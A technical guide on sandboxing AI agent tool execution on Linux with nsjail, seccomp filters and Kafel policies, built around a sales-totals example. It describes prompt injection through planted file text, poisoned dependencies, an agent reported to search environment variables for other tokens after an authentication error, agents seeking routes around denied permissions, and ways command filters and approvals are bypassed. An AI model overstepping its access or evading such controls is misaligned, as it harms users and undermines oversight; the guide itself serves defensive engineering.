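# Sandboxing AI agent tool execution with system-call filtering and full input/output capture

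## What happens when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run programs, query databases or send messages. Sandboxing means running a program under limits that hold whatever the program tries to do. Browsers have long sandboxed code from web pages. Agents give the technique a new use because they may write a program and run it seconds later, before anyone has read it. On Linux, a lightweight way to contain such a program is to start it with a launcher such as nsjail, which limits what the program can see of the machine. A seccomp filter, a small rule program inside the operating system, then blocks operations the tool does not need, and a separate process records the tool's input and output. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for Apple computers, reports, based on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run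 them without a sandbox.

### From proposal to result

A language model only produces output for other software to read. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model can answer with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, runs the tool and sends the result back, and the model continues with another call or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same division of labour. For some tools, such as web search, the model provider's servers run the tool and return the result instead of the harness.

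A developer can enforce rules in this gap between request and action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) recommends treating model outputs as proposals rather than commands. The model can behave unpredictably as long as every effect on the outside world first passes a check that always gives the same answer to the same input.

Take an agent whose user wants sales totals by region from the file /work/data.csv, delivered to one web service. The harness offers a tool that runs Python code and then sends the result to that service. The model's call might look like this:

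```
{"call_id": "c1",
 "name": "run_python",
 "arguments": {"code": "import csv ...", "input": "/work/data.csv"}}
```

From here the call passes through six steps.

1. Proposal. The model emits the call. Nothing has happened to the file or the network yet, and the Python is still only a string.
2. Check. The harness confirms that the tool exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that this user and task have the right to use it. It also checks the credential, a secret such as an API key, that the web service will demand. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, allow four outcomes: run the call, refuse it, ask a person, or alter it first.
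3. Launch. A supervisor, which is a trusted process outside the sandbox, starts the tool with its limits already in place.
4. Run. The Python reads the file and adds up the sales, and the tool sends the totals to the service.
5. Capture. The supervisor stores the code, the input, the output, any error text and the exit status.
6. Return. The harness strips any secrets it finds in the output and adds the rest to the text the model reads next.

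Sigdel and Baral tried to measure how much misuse the check can stop by itself. They replayed scripted tool calls in 225 runs, with simulated tools, and corrupted about a fifth of the eligible calls with misuse such as file paths outside the working directory. Checking argument types stopped none of the misuse, even with a list of permitted tools added. Rules on argument values, together with limits on the number and cost of calls, stopped 60% of it, and a stricter policy with approvals stopped 68%. But the share of tasks completed fell from 36% with no policy to 13% with the rules and limits, and to 7% with the stricter policy. No language model took part, so the results are weak evidence of how often real agents fail. They do illustrate a difficulty with checking calls before launch, when the harness can examine only the arguments, and the argument that matters for run_python is an entire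 program.

### Process, kernel and system call

A process is a running program with its own memory. The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among processes. The processor enforces the separation between them. The textbook chapter *Mechanism* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) explains that ordinary programs run in a restricted "user mode", in which they cannot issue requests to a disk. If a program tries, the processor raises an exception and the operating system will probably kill the process. Only the kernel runs in the privileged mode that can operate devices.

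A program that needs the disk must make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do the work. The program puts the number of the service it wants, and the arguments, where the kernel expects them. It then executes a special instruction that jumps into the kernel and raises the privilege level at the same time. The kernel checks the number, runs its own code for that service, and returns to the program in user mode. The program can choose which service to request, but not which kernel address to jump to. Most operating systems offer a few hundred system calls. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel.

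Python programmers rarely notice the system calls their code makes. A line that opens /work/data.csv goes through the Python interpreter and a system library, which makes a system call named openat. Contacting the web service uses connect, among other calls, and starting another program uses execve. The kernel controls access to files, network hardware and other processes' memory. The tool can do any calculation in its own memory, but it needs the kernel's help to change a file, reach another machine or interfere with another process.

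Some system calls give a process lasting access. Once the kernel has mapped a file into a process's memory, the process can change the file with ordinary memory writes, so the sandbox has to refuse access when the process requests the mapping. A program stuck in an endless loop may also make no system calls. A hardware timer still returns control to the kernel, but the sandbox needs a separate time limit to end the run.

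The harness has no comparable view. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's security testers, points out that an application can inspect a tool call beforehand but can't see or control what happens once a separate process starts. Operating-system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

### Four sources of harm

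The simplest source of harm is a mistaken command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 130 of them, the model chose an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped tilde means "home" to a command shell. People are more likely to report disasters than uneventful runs, so these counts are little guide to how often agents go wrong.

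In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately plants text in material the model will read, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attack works because the user's request and the contents of a file reach the model through the same channel. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular personal-assistant agents and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. In the sales example, a cell in data.csv could hold such text. The first script prints a few rows, including that cell, the harness returns them to the model, and the model's next script carries out the attacker's instructions. Zhong and colleagues found injection in only 21 of their reports, while NVIDIA ranks it as the main threat to coding agents. These findings are compatible because victims may not notice a theft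 and so may not report it.

A malicious package or tool can do harm even when the model and the user both behave sensibly. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs a routine build command on a project with a poisoned dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, and changes the user's shell settings. Models also invent package names, and *SideKernel* lists malware installed under such names as a risk. Pirch and colleagues cite a count of hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, in February 2026.

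Finally, a model may knowingly exceed its task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Anthropic calls this overeagerness and lists a model with its own goals as a separate threat. Either kind of model may keep trying after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission.

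A sandbox treats all four causes alike. The kernel receives a request to open an SSH key as the same call number, arguments and process identity whether a typo, a planted sentence, a bad package or the model's own plan produced it. A rule that blocks access to the key therefore works in every case, without anyone having to diagnose the cause first. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion for its own list of threats, recommending that the action be blocked whichever threat caused it.

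A sandbox that is strong enough against accidents, such as typos, can be too weak against hostile code, which might search for a flaw in the kernel. A capable model determined to finish its task might also search for one.

A sandbox does not prevent harm within the permissions it grants, whatever the source. If the tool may write to /work/data.csv, a faulty script can ruin the file. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the allowed workspace but did more than anyone had asked. Wang and Zheng (2026), who present a Linux sandbox for agent code in *Sandlock*, argue that prompt injection becomes dangerous when a single context combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Confining one process cannot separate the three, because legitimate work often needs them all. For example, the sales tool reads company figures and connects to a web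 service, and the file it reads may contain a stranger's text. Wang and Zheng suggest splitting such a task into stages, so that the stage that handles untrusted content has no network access.

### Why approvals and command rules fall short

Most harnesses try to prevent harm by prompting the user for permission before acting. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds that commercial agents rely heavily on these prompts and cautions that tired users ignore warnings or grant too much access.

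The best numbers on user approval come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone proves little, since most prompts concern harmless commands. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results while arguing for an automatic replacement for the prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so people at work may do somewhat better, but they would have to do far better for approval to count as a barrier. Users do object in other cases, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents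 for approval.

Even attentive users would miss some attacks, because the prompt often omits what matters. In the poisoned-dependency case, the user sees an ordinary build command. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, tested a proprietary assistant for fixing software bugs and found that attackers could hide instructions in a bug report that were visible to the agent but not to a person viewing the page.

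Anthropic's replacement is a second model that evaluates each action. It blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment, far more than the testers did. In an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it missed 17%. It is useful as a layer in front of a sandbox, but it misses too many actions to be a good substitute for one.

Harnesses also match the text of commands against lists of allowed and forbidden patterns. Zhong and colleagues counted 122 such rules, in 5,600 lines of code, in one popular coding assistant. These rules can fail because different commands can have the same effect. For example, a rule against the delete command rm doesn't block Python's delete function or the several other utilities that remove files. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 of their 290 reports to filters that checked a command's text rather than its effect. Allowing a command can be as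 risky as failing to forbid one. In the bug-fixing assistant, Eykholt and colleagues found that some approved utilities could start other programs, which let an attacker run arbitrary code on the hosting platform.

Filtering the Python code works no better. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an analytics library, similar to the sales example, that turned plain-language questions into Python and ran it. The library screened the code for dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's testers reached those operations indirectly, through other code that the screen trusted. They concluded that the code had to run in isolation. A kernel rule applies to the operation itself, however the code spells it. Every way of deleting a file from Python ends in one of a few system calls.

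### What the sandbox has to trust

Wang and Zheng make the usual assumptions. They trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the harness, and they assume that the sandboxed process may run code or consume data influenced by an attacker. For the sales tool, the untrusted parts include the model's Python code, every package it imports and the contents of data.csv. The model is also untrusted, and Sharma and Shah place it outside the set of components that must work correctly for the rules to hold.

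Under this assumption, Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces), attackers who already hold high privileges on the machine, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. The assumption also relies heavily on the harness, which processes untrusted text from the model and from every tool's output. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the text-processing code can also bypass the file rules.

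## How nsjail isolates a process

The supervisor can start the Python code through nsjail, a process sandbox that limits one process and its descendants, which still share the host's kernel. nsjail relies mostly on restrictions that the kernel already offers, turning them on and then starting the tool under them. Morph's *nsjail* (2026), a vendor's guide to sandboxing AI code, points out that this requires neither a container runtime nor a virtual machine.

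The NsJail README lists three older uses: isolating network services such as web and DNS servers, hosting security competitions, and containing fuzzers, which send an operating system odd requests to find bugs. The competitions are the most similar to running an agent's tools, because contestants take over a deliberately flawed program and run their own code, so the organisers have to plan for hostile code from the start. The project is in Google's GitHub account, but the README states that it is not an official Google product.

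nsjail has four run modes. In LISTEN mode it waits on a network port and starts a fresh jailed process for each connection, which suits competitions. RERUN starts the same program again each time it ends, which suits fuzzing. ONCE runs a program a single time and exits. EXECVE also runs it once, but nsjail replaces itself with the program and leaves no parent process behind, so something else has to stop a run that takes too long. ONCE fits a tool call best. Each call gets a new jail, and nothing carries over to the next call except the files in directories that the jail shares with the host.

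### The launch, step by step

nsjail must carry out most of the launch steps in a fixed order. It builds the tool's file tree before dropping its administrative privileges, because building the tree requires them. An unprivileged process must set a flag called no-new-privileges before it can install a seccomp filter. nsjail installs the filter last, because the filter would block system calls that the earlier steps need.

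nsjail begins by creating a process in a set of new namespaces. A namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of one kind of resource. By default nsjail creates seven, for process numbers, the network, users, mounted files, inter-process communication, the hostname and the kernel's resource groups. An eighth, for clocks, is optional.

In the README's sample sessions, listing the running processes from a shell in the jail shows only the shell, as process 1, and the listing command. The sales script likewise couldn't see the harness, signal it or read its memory. When process 1 exits, the kernel kills everything else in that namespace, so the script can't leave a program running in the background. The only network interface listed in the jail is loopback, which a machine uses to connect to itself. An attempt to contact the web service fails. So does an attempt to reach a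 database on the host's loopback address, because the jail's loopback is separate. The namespace for inter-process communication cuts the script off from shared-memory segments that host programs use, and the remaining namespaces mostly hide details such as the host's name.

The user namespace allows nsjail to do all this without root. Inside it, the new process holds every administrative privilege, but only over things in the new namespaces. nsjail also maps the process's user and group numbers, which Linux uses to decide who may open what. In one sample session, nsjail starts a shell as user 0, which normally means root, and its log shows that number mapped to an ordinary host user, 69664. Files that belong to the host's real root appear in the shell under the number 65534, which Linux shows for an unmapped user or group.

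This mapping gives limited protection. When the tool opens a file, the kernel applies the outside identity, which by default is the account that started nsjail. Android's build system uses nsjail, and a comment in its code, in the copy hosted by AICP, calls the inside numbers "rather arbitrary" because they map back to the real ones for filesystem operations. If a developer starts nsjail from a personal account, a tool that runs as "user 99999" can still read any file in the jail that the developer can read. Starting nsjail from a dedicated account with access to /work and little else avoids this, as does mapping the tool to a spare host identity that the administrator has set aside.

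nsjail next sets up the files the process can see. It can use a prepared directory as the jail's root. Otherwise, as the sample sessions show, it starts with an empty, read-only, in-memory filesystem and attaches only what the configuration lists. A bind mount makes an existing host file or directory appear at a chosen place in the new tree, either read-only or writable. nsjail then switches to the new tree with the pivot_root system call, which leaves the process with no path back to the old one. An option selects an older method for systems where pivot_root does not work, but according to the help text, a process can escape that method in some configurations.

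In another session the jail holds the search program find, some libraries, one device file and the kernel's process information. Searching from the root down, find lists 2,289 entries, while an ordinary Linux installation has hundreds of thousands of files. The user's SSH key isn't among them. Trying to open it would return "no such file" rather than "permission denied", so incorrect permissions on the key on the host could not expose it. By default nsjail treats every mount as mandatory and won't start the tool if it can't attach one.

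nsjail now gives up the privileges it used. Linux splits root's power into capabilities, such as the right to mount filesystems or to reconfigure the network. *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, a guide from the hosting company Fly.io, explains that the split means programs rarely need full superuser access. The sales tool needs no capabilities at all, and nsjail drops them all unless the configuration says otherwise. If the tool kept them, it could undo earlier steps, for example by remounting a read-only file as writable. Two of the README's sample commands do keep every capability, so they make poor templates for untrusted code. A process can also gain new capabilities by creating a further user namespace inside the jail, which exposes more of the kernel to attack, and the seccomp filter should refuse that request.

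The kernel limits each process's address space, processor time, open files and the size of any file it writes. A memory request that would exceed the address-space limit fails, and Python usually reports a memory error. nsjail's parent process enforces the wall-clock limit by killing the tool when the time is up. This stops scripts that sleep or wait forever, which use too little processor time to reach the kernel's limit.

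By default, nsjail clears the environment, the named text values that a process inherits from whatever started it. Harnesses often keep API keys there, and Anthropic's overeager agent looked there for tokens. nsjail also closes every open file and connection except standard input, standard output and standard error. The kernel checks access when a process opens a file, so a file the harness had already opened would otherwise stay usable in the jail, even if the jail's new file tree left it out. nsjail also detaches the tool from the user's terminal. Its configuration schema marks the option to skip this step as dangerous, because a jailed program could then put characters into the terminal as if the user had typed them.

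Programs such as sudo carry a mark in the filesystem that makes them run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's. When nsjail sets the no-new-privileges flag, the kernel ignores that mark for the tool and all its descendants, and no process can clear the flag. The tool can still run sudo if the file is in the jail, but it gains no privileges by doing so.

Finally, nsjail installs the seccomp filter, if the configuration supplies one, and calls execve to start the program. The filter is already active by then, so it has to permit execve. The README shows an example session in which a shell runs under a filter that permits execve. When the user runs the command id, the kernel kills it with the message "Bad system call", and the session ends with status 159. That status is 128 plus 31, the number of the signal the kernel sends for a forbidden call, which helps a supervisor tell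 a policy violation from an ordinary bug. The sample configuration in a newer nsjail README permits only read, write and two exit calls, so a program started under it should die before its first instruction.

### A configuration for the sales tool

nsjail accepts its settings as command-line options or as a text file. The following file would suit the run_python tool:

```
name: "run_python"
mode: ONCE
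cwd: "/work"
log_file: "/var/log/nsjail/run_python.log"

clone_newnet: true
uidmap { inside_id: "99999" outside_id: "" count: 1 }
gidmap { inside_id: "99999" outside_id: "" count: 1 }

mount { src: "/usr"   dst: "/usr"   is_bind: true rw: false }
mount { src: "/lib"   dst: "/lib"   is_bind: true rw: false }
mount { src: "/lib64" dst: "/lib64" is_bind: true rw: false }
mount { dst: "/tmp" fstype: "tmpfs" options: "size=67108864"
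        rw: true noexec: true }
mount { src: "/work" dst: "/work" is_bind: true
        rw: true noexec: true }
mount { src: "/work/data.csv" dst: "/work/data.csv"
        is_bind: true rw: false }

keep_caps: false
keep_env: false
envar: "HOME=/tmp"
envar: "LANG=C.UTF-8"

time_limit: 30
rlimit_as: 512
rlimit_cpu: 20
rlimit_fsize: 64
rlimit_nofile: 64

use_cgroupv2: true
cgroup_mem_max: 536870912
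cgroup_mem_swap_max: 0
cgroup_pids_max: 64
cgroup_cpu_ms_per_sec: 1000

seccomp_policy_file: "/etc/nsjail/run_python.policy"
exec_bin { path: "/usr/bin/python3" arg: "-I" arg: "-" }
```

The last line starts Python. The lone hyphen makes Python read its program from standard input, so the supervisor can pipe in the model's code without putting a script file in the jail. The -I flag stops Python from importing modules from the current directory. Without it, Python could import a csv.py left in /work by an earlier call instead of the standard csv module.

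The first three mounts supply the interpreter and its libraries, which the script can read but not change. /tmp is a 64 MB scratch area in memory that disappears with the jail. /work is a directory on the host, so whatever the script writes there survives. The final mount places a read-only view of data.csv over the original, so the script can create new files beside it but not overwrite it. This mount must come after the /work mount to sit on top of it. The noexec setting on /work and /tmp prevents the kernel from directly running a program that the script writes there. Python can still read and interpret a script stored in either directory, so noexec adds only a little protection.

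If several calls run at once, each should get its own working directory. Chromium's nsjail configuration for a compilation service does this, and according to a comment in the file, the input directory can be writable because each request has a separate one. A script may leave a symbolic link in /work that points to a file outside the jail. If the supervisor follows the link, it will copy that file, and any secrets in it, into the results. The supervisor should therefore refuse symbolic links when it collects files, or take results only from standard output.

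The configuration gives the script no network access, so the script prints the totals and trusted code outside the jail sends them to the web service. The line `clone_newnet: true` repeats nsjail's default, but including it keeps the script off the network if that default changes.

The empty outside_id means the account that starts nsjail, which should be the dedicated one. That account also needs write access to the part of the kernel's cgroup directory where nsjail sets the group limits, and an administrator normally has to grant this access. The log_file line keeps nsjail's messages separate from the tool's. By default, nsjail writes its messages to standard error, where they would mix with the Python error text that the supervisor records.

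### What the defaults leave open

A much shorter file would also work, because nsjail has a default for almost every setting. These are the main defaults in Android's source-tree copy of the schema, last updated on 29 March 2022.

| Setting | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 600 seconds | Ten minutes of work on every processor |
| Address space | 4,096 MB per process | Any total across processes |
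| Open files | 32 per process | Another 32 for each new process |
| File size | 1 MB per file | Any number of files |
| Group memory and process count | No cap | Growth until the host's own limits stop it |
| System-call policy | None | Every system call that the kernel grants an ordinary process |

These values may have changed since. The newer README repeats the 600-second default but gives no default for the other limits. An older schema in Chromium's repository sets the address-space default at 512 MB, an eighth of the 2022 figure, so the project has changed a default at least once. It is safer to explicitly set every limit that matters, as the sales configuration does.

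The default root directory differs between versions of nsjail's documentation. In the 2022 help text, the jail has no root directory unless the user supplies one, so its file tree starts empty. The newer README gives the default as "/", which would put the host's whole file tree in the jail. This looks like a documentation error, because the same README includes a command that lists a few mounts and no root as a way to run a program with minimal filesystem access. In the sample sessions, nsjail logs each mount as it starts, so an administrator can check the default in an installed version by reading the log.

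The newer README's sample configuration does mount the whole host root, read-only. On a development machine, this stops the sandboxed process from changing files but lets it read them, including the SSH key. Chromium's configuration does the same with better reason. According to a comment, nsjail runs inside a Docker container there, so the mounted root is the container's and not a person's computer.

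Deployments tend to loosen nsjail's numeric defaults. The 1 MB limit on file size causes particular trouble. Chromium lifts it, with a comment that the default may fail with "File too large", and so does snekbox, an open-source program that executes Python code under nsjail. Android's configuration for building its AndroidX libraries inherits the parent process's limits on memory, processor time and file size, and sets no time limit. That is reasonable for a long build of known source code, but unsuitable for a script that nobody has read. Lifting the file limit removes little protection, because the limit applies to each file separately, and a script can still fill 1 GB by writing a thousand 1 MB files. If disk space matters, /work needs a quota or a filesystem of fixed size.

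The time limits leave a similar gap. On a machine with 16 processor cores, processes that run for the default 600 seconds can use 16 × 600 = 9,600 seconds of processor time. The default limit of 600 processor-seconds doesn't prevent this, because it applies to each process separately. In the sales configuration, cgroup_cpu_ms_per_sec limits the whole jail to 1,000 milliseconds of processor time per second, the equivalent of one core. With a 30-second time limit, a run can use about 30 processor-seconds, however many processes it starts.

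### Why a memory limit needs a cgroup

The distinction between a process and a group matters most for memory. The line rlimit_as: 512 limits each process to 512 MB of address space. If the script starts another process, that process gets 512 MB of its own. With 64 processes the jail may claim

64 × 512 MB = 32,768 MB = 32 GB,

and with the 2022 default of 4,096 MB per process the figure is 256 GB. Address space is memory that a process has reserved, and a program can reserve memory without using it, so these totals are ceilings. But a faulty or hostile script can use all that it reserves. When a host runs out of memory, the kernel picks a process to kill, and it may well pick the harness. The newer README lists an option, oom_score_adj, that can make the kernel prefer a victim inside the jail.

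A control group (cgroup) is a set of processes whose resource use the kernel counts together. Setting cgroup_mem_max to 536,870,912 bytes gives all 64 processes a shared limit of 512 MB, or 8 MB each on average. If they need more and the kernel can't free any, it kills a process in the group. The shared limit also covers files in the in-memory /tmp, which the per-process limit largely excludes. Swap space counts separately, so cgroup_mem_swap_max: 0 stops the jail from moving excess memory to disk. cgroup_pids_max: 64 limits the jail to 64 processes. Without it, a script that keeps copying itself could start thousands. The kernel also has an older limit on process count, but it counts all of a user's processes across all jails. This limit is tricky to use, according to a comment in nsjail's schema, and nsjail leaves it at the inherited value.

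The per-process limit is still useful because a script that hits it gets an ordinary Python error that the model can read and act on, whereas a script that hits the group limit is usually killed. But setting it too low breaks legitimate programs, because numerical libraries often start a thread for each processor core and each thread reserves its own address space. This is probably why snekbox allows 700 MB and sets five environment variables that limit such libraries to five threads. It also stops each run after six seconds, compared with nsjail's default of 600. A tool that loads a large table for analysis would need more memory and more time.

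### Version 3.6

nsjail 3.6 came out in March 2026, and Arch Linux's *nsjail 3.6-8* (2026) shows the distribution still packaging that version on 25 November. Installed, it takes up less than 1 MB. Two of its changes concern whether nsjail enforces what the administrator wrote.

An nsjail configuration can split its system-call policy over several seccomp_string lines. Chromium's compilation service does this, with the opening "ALLOW {" on a line of its own. According to NewReleases' *nsjail-3.6*, a copy of the release notes, version 3.6 fixes how nsjail assembles these lines, so that it joins them and compiles them together. A fragment such as "ALLOW {" is incomplete by itself. A version that fails to join the lines might refuse to start, or it might enforce only part of the policy, which would be worse because the tool could appear to run normally. The sales configuration avoids the problem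 by keeping its policy in a separate file.

The other change makes read-only mounts more reliable. Under the kernel's older mount interface, nsjail creates a read-only bind mount by attaching the directory and then remounting it as read-only. If the second step has no effect, the directory stays writable even though it is configured as read-only. Newer kernels also have a second mount interface, and nsjail 3.6 improves the handling of both.

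An administrator can test for both faults in a minute by running a program in the jail that tries to overwrite data.csv and then makes a system call that the policy forbids. The write should fail, and the call should end the program. The supervisor should run this test at start-up, because a kernel upgrade or a new nsjail package could change the result even if the configuration stays the same.

The release also builds in pasta, a helper program that gives a jail network access without root privileges. The sales configuration does not need it.

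### Other launchers

nsjail can run from an ordinary account only if the host lets ordinary users create user namespaces. Some administrators turn that off because of the kernel flaws it has exposed, and nsjail then has to start as root. Containers complicate matters further. The README's command for running nsjail inside Docker includes the --privileged option, which removes most of the container's own restrictions. A program that escaped from nsjail there would find itself in a container that hardly confines it.

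Three other launchers use much the same kernel features as nsjail. Firejail was designed for desktop use and includes ready-made profiles for browsers and document viewers. sysdesign-wiki, a third-party summary of such tools, contrasts it with nsjail, which needs an explicit configuration. It also notes that Firejail is a setuid program, meaning it runs as root no matter who starts it. Firejail therefore works where ordinary users can't create user namespaces, but a flaw in it could give a local user control of the machine. Its profiles would help little with run_python, which runs newly written programs that have no profile.

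Google's *Minijail* is used in Chrome OS and Android. It includes a launcher like nsjail and a library that lets a program sandbox itself after finishing any work that needs privileges. It is usually used for system services that start as root and then give up their privileges, though it can also work through user namespaces. According to ChromiumOS's manual page, its configuration file lists the same long options that the command line accepts. The library is of little use for the sales tool because the model's code can't be trusted to confine itself.

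Bubblewrap, which the Flatpak packaging system uses to run desktop applications, is the closest alternative for an agent. Like nsjail, it uses user namespaces to run from an ordinary account. It builds the file tree from a list of mounts on the command line and has no configuration file comparable to nsjail's. It sets no limits on time, memory or process count, so the supervisor has to impose those limits by other means. It also needs a compiled seccomp filter, whereas nsjail accepts a readable list of system calls and compiles it at launch.

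## How seccomp filters system calls

The sales configuration names a policy file, /etc/nsjail/run_python.policy, which nsjail turns into a seccomp filter. The filter restricts which system calls a script can make, in addition to the limits that mounts and namespaces place on what it can find. The kernel checks every call against the filter before executing it.

Many of the system calls that Linux offers go unused for a program's entire life. Each unused call still gives hostile code a way to reach a possible flaw in the kernel, and a seccomp filter can block that call. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and describes filters as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

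### What a filter receives and returns

A filter is a short program in BPF, a simple language that engineers first used to select network packets. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, describes its limits: a filter can have at most 4,096 instructions and can only jump forward, so it always finishes. For each system call, the kernel gives the filter the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six argument values. When the sales script opens its file, the filter receives numbers like those in the middle column:

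```
call number     257              openat
architecture    0xC000003E       64-bit x86
called from     0x7F3A91C1E4D0   an address in the C library
argument 1      0xFFFFFF9C       start from the current directory
argument 2      0x7F3A8F20B6E0   where the text "/work/data.csv" begins
argument 3      0x80000          read only; close on execve
arguments 4-6   (unused here)
```

A simple filter checks the architecture and then compares the call number with each permitted number in turn:

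```
if architecture is not 0xC000003E:  kill the process
if call number is 0 (read):         allow
if call number is 1 (write):        allow
...
otherwise:                          kill the process
```

Filters also keep no state between calls. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) explains that a filter's result depends only on the current call's number and arguments. A filter therefore can't permit the execve that starts Python and refuse a later one.

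The filter returns one of eight results. This table lists them from strictest to most permissive.

| Result | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process without running the call |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the program a signal, which it can handle |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chooses |
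| Notify | Passes the decision to a supervisor outside the sandbox |
| Trace | Passes the decision to a tracer, a process that controls another as a debugger does |
| Log | Records the call and runs it |
| Allow | Runs the call |

According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, current kernels kill the process if a filter returns any other value. An invalid return value therefore fails closed, meaning the kernel refuses the operation.

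A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call and applies the strictest result. If nsjail's filter returns an error for a call and a later filter allows it, the script still gets the error. Linux provides no way to remove a filter. Every thread and process the script creates inherits its filters, and they stay in force when execve replaces one program with another. *SYSPART* (2023) explains that if a program could restore a forbidden call, an attacker who took over the program could too.

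Adding a filter can still weaken a sandbox that relies on a tracer. Trail of Bits' *Seccomp*, a security firm's checklist, notes that "notify" takes precedence over "trace", so a new filter that returns "notify" could take decisions away from the tracer. The safest remedy is to stop sandboxed programs from installing filters.

nsjail sets the no-new-privileges flag before installing the filter. Without this flag, a user could start a root-owned program under a filter that falsely reported success when the program tried to give up root privileges, and the program would keep running as root.

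### Kafel and the restricted shell

nsjail policies use Kafel, a small language that compiles to BPF. A Kafel policy groups system calls under the result they should produce. The first matching rule decides, and a DEFAULT line covers everything else. If the author leaves out that line, the default is KILL. Policies can define named constants and include other files, so several tools can share a common base.

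The NsJail README's restricted shell runs under a policy that permits 28 calls, shortened here:

```
ALLOW { write, execve, brk, access, mmap, open, openat, ... exit_group }
DEFAULT KILL
```

In this session, `id` terminates with "Bad system call". The shell calls `clone` to create a child process, and the child calls `execve` to run `id`. The policy permits both calls, but the child has inherited the filter and soon makes a call that the policy omits, so the kernel kills it. The shell keeps running until the user types `exit`, then ends with the status of its last command, 159, which indicates a forbidden call.

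The session output doesn't identify the fatal call, but getgroups is a likely candidate. It returns the additional groups that id prints, and the policy omits it while permitting the calls that return a process's user and group numbers. A supervisor should treat status 159 as a clue rather than proof that seccomp killed the process, because any script can exit with that number. The kernel's log of seccomp results is better evidence.

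Kafel's KILL action, used in this example, would be a poor choice for Python because it ends only the thread that made the call. The id command has one thread, but a Python program may have several. If the killed thread held a lock, the others could wait for it until the time limit. KILL_PROCESS avoids this by ending the whole process.

### A policy for the sales tool

The following policy would be a reasonable starting point for run_python on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine:

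```
POLICY run_python {
  ALLOW {
    execve, exit, exit_group,
    brk, mmap, munmap, mremap, mprotect, madvise,
    read, write, pread64, lseek, close, dup, fcntl, ioctl,
    openat, access, newstat, newfstat, newfstatat,
    readlink, getdents64, getcwd,
    arch_prctl, set_tid_address, set_robust_list, rseq, futex,
    rt_sigaction, rt_sigprocmask, rt_sigreturn, sigaltstack,
    getpid, gettid, getuid, geteuid, getgid, getegid,
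    getrandom, clock_gettime, sysinfo, prlimit64,
    sched_getaffinity,
    clone(flags) { (flags & 0x7E030000) == 0x00010000 }
  },
  ERRNO(1) { socket, clone, unlink, unlinkat, rmdir },
  KILL_PROCESS { ptrace, bpf, mount, unshare, setns,
                 init_module, finit_module, kexec_load }
}
USE run_python DEFAULT ERRNO(38)
```

The filter permits 46 system calls. Adding up a column of sales figures needs hardly any of them, but most are allowed because Python uses them to start, load its libraries and manage memory.

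The rule for clone lets the script start threads, which numerical libraries often need, but not new processes. In the flags argument, the bit 0x00010000 specifies a thread, and the bits in 0x7E020000 specify new namespaces. The rule allows the call only if the thread bit is set and all the namespace bits are clear. Any other use of clone falls through to the next block, which returns error 1, "Operation not permitted". The rule therefore also prevents the script from using clone to create another user namespace.

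The same block refuses network sockets and file deletion with error 1, which Python reports as a PermissionError that the model can read. The policy kills the process if it makes calls that debug other programs, load code into the kernel or rearrange namespaces, since a sales script doesn't need them. Any call the policy doesn't list fails with error 38, "Function not implemented".

The script can still replace itself with another program in the jail, because the filter has to allow execve for nsjail to start Python. The script gains little from this, since the new program runs in the same jail under the same filter. The script can also empty a file in /work by opening it for writing. The filter can't prevent this, but the read-only mount protects data.csv.

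### What argument rules can check

Suppose the developer wanted the tool to contact the web service itself. The jail would need a network connection, and the policy would need to permit sockets. An argument rule could limit them to IPv4, which has the number 2 among Linux's address families:

```
ALLOW { socket(domain) { domain == 2 } }
```

This would keep the tool away from the kernel code behind every other address family. For example, *seccomp.rs* in evalbox, a sandbox for running code, blocks the Netlink family, which programs use to configure the network. But no rule could limit the tool to one server, because the program gives `connect` a pointer to the server's address, and a filter can't read the memory it points to.

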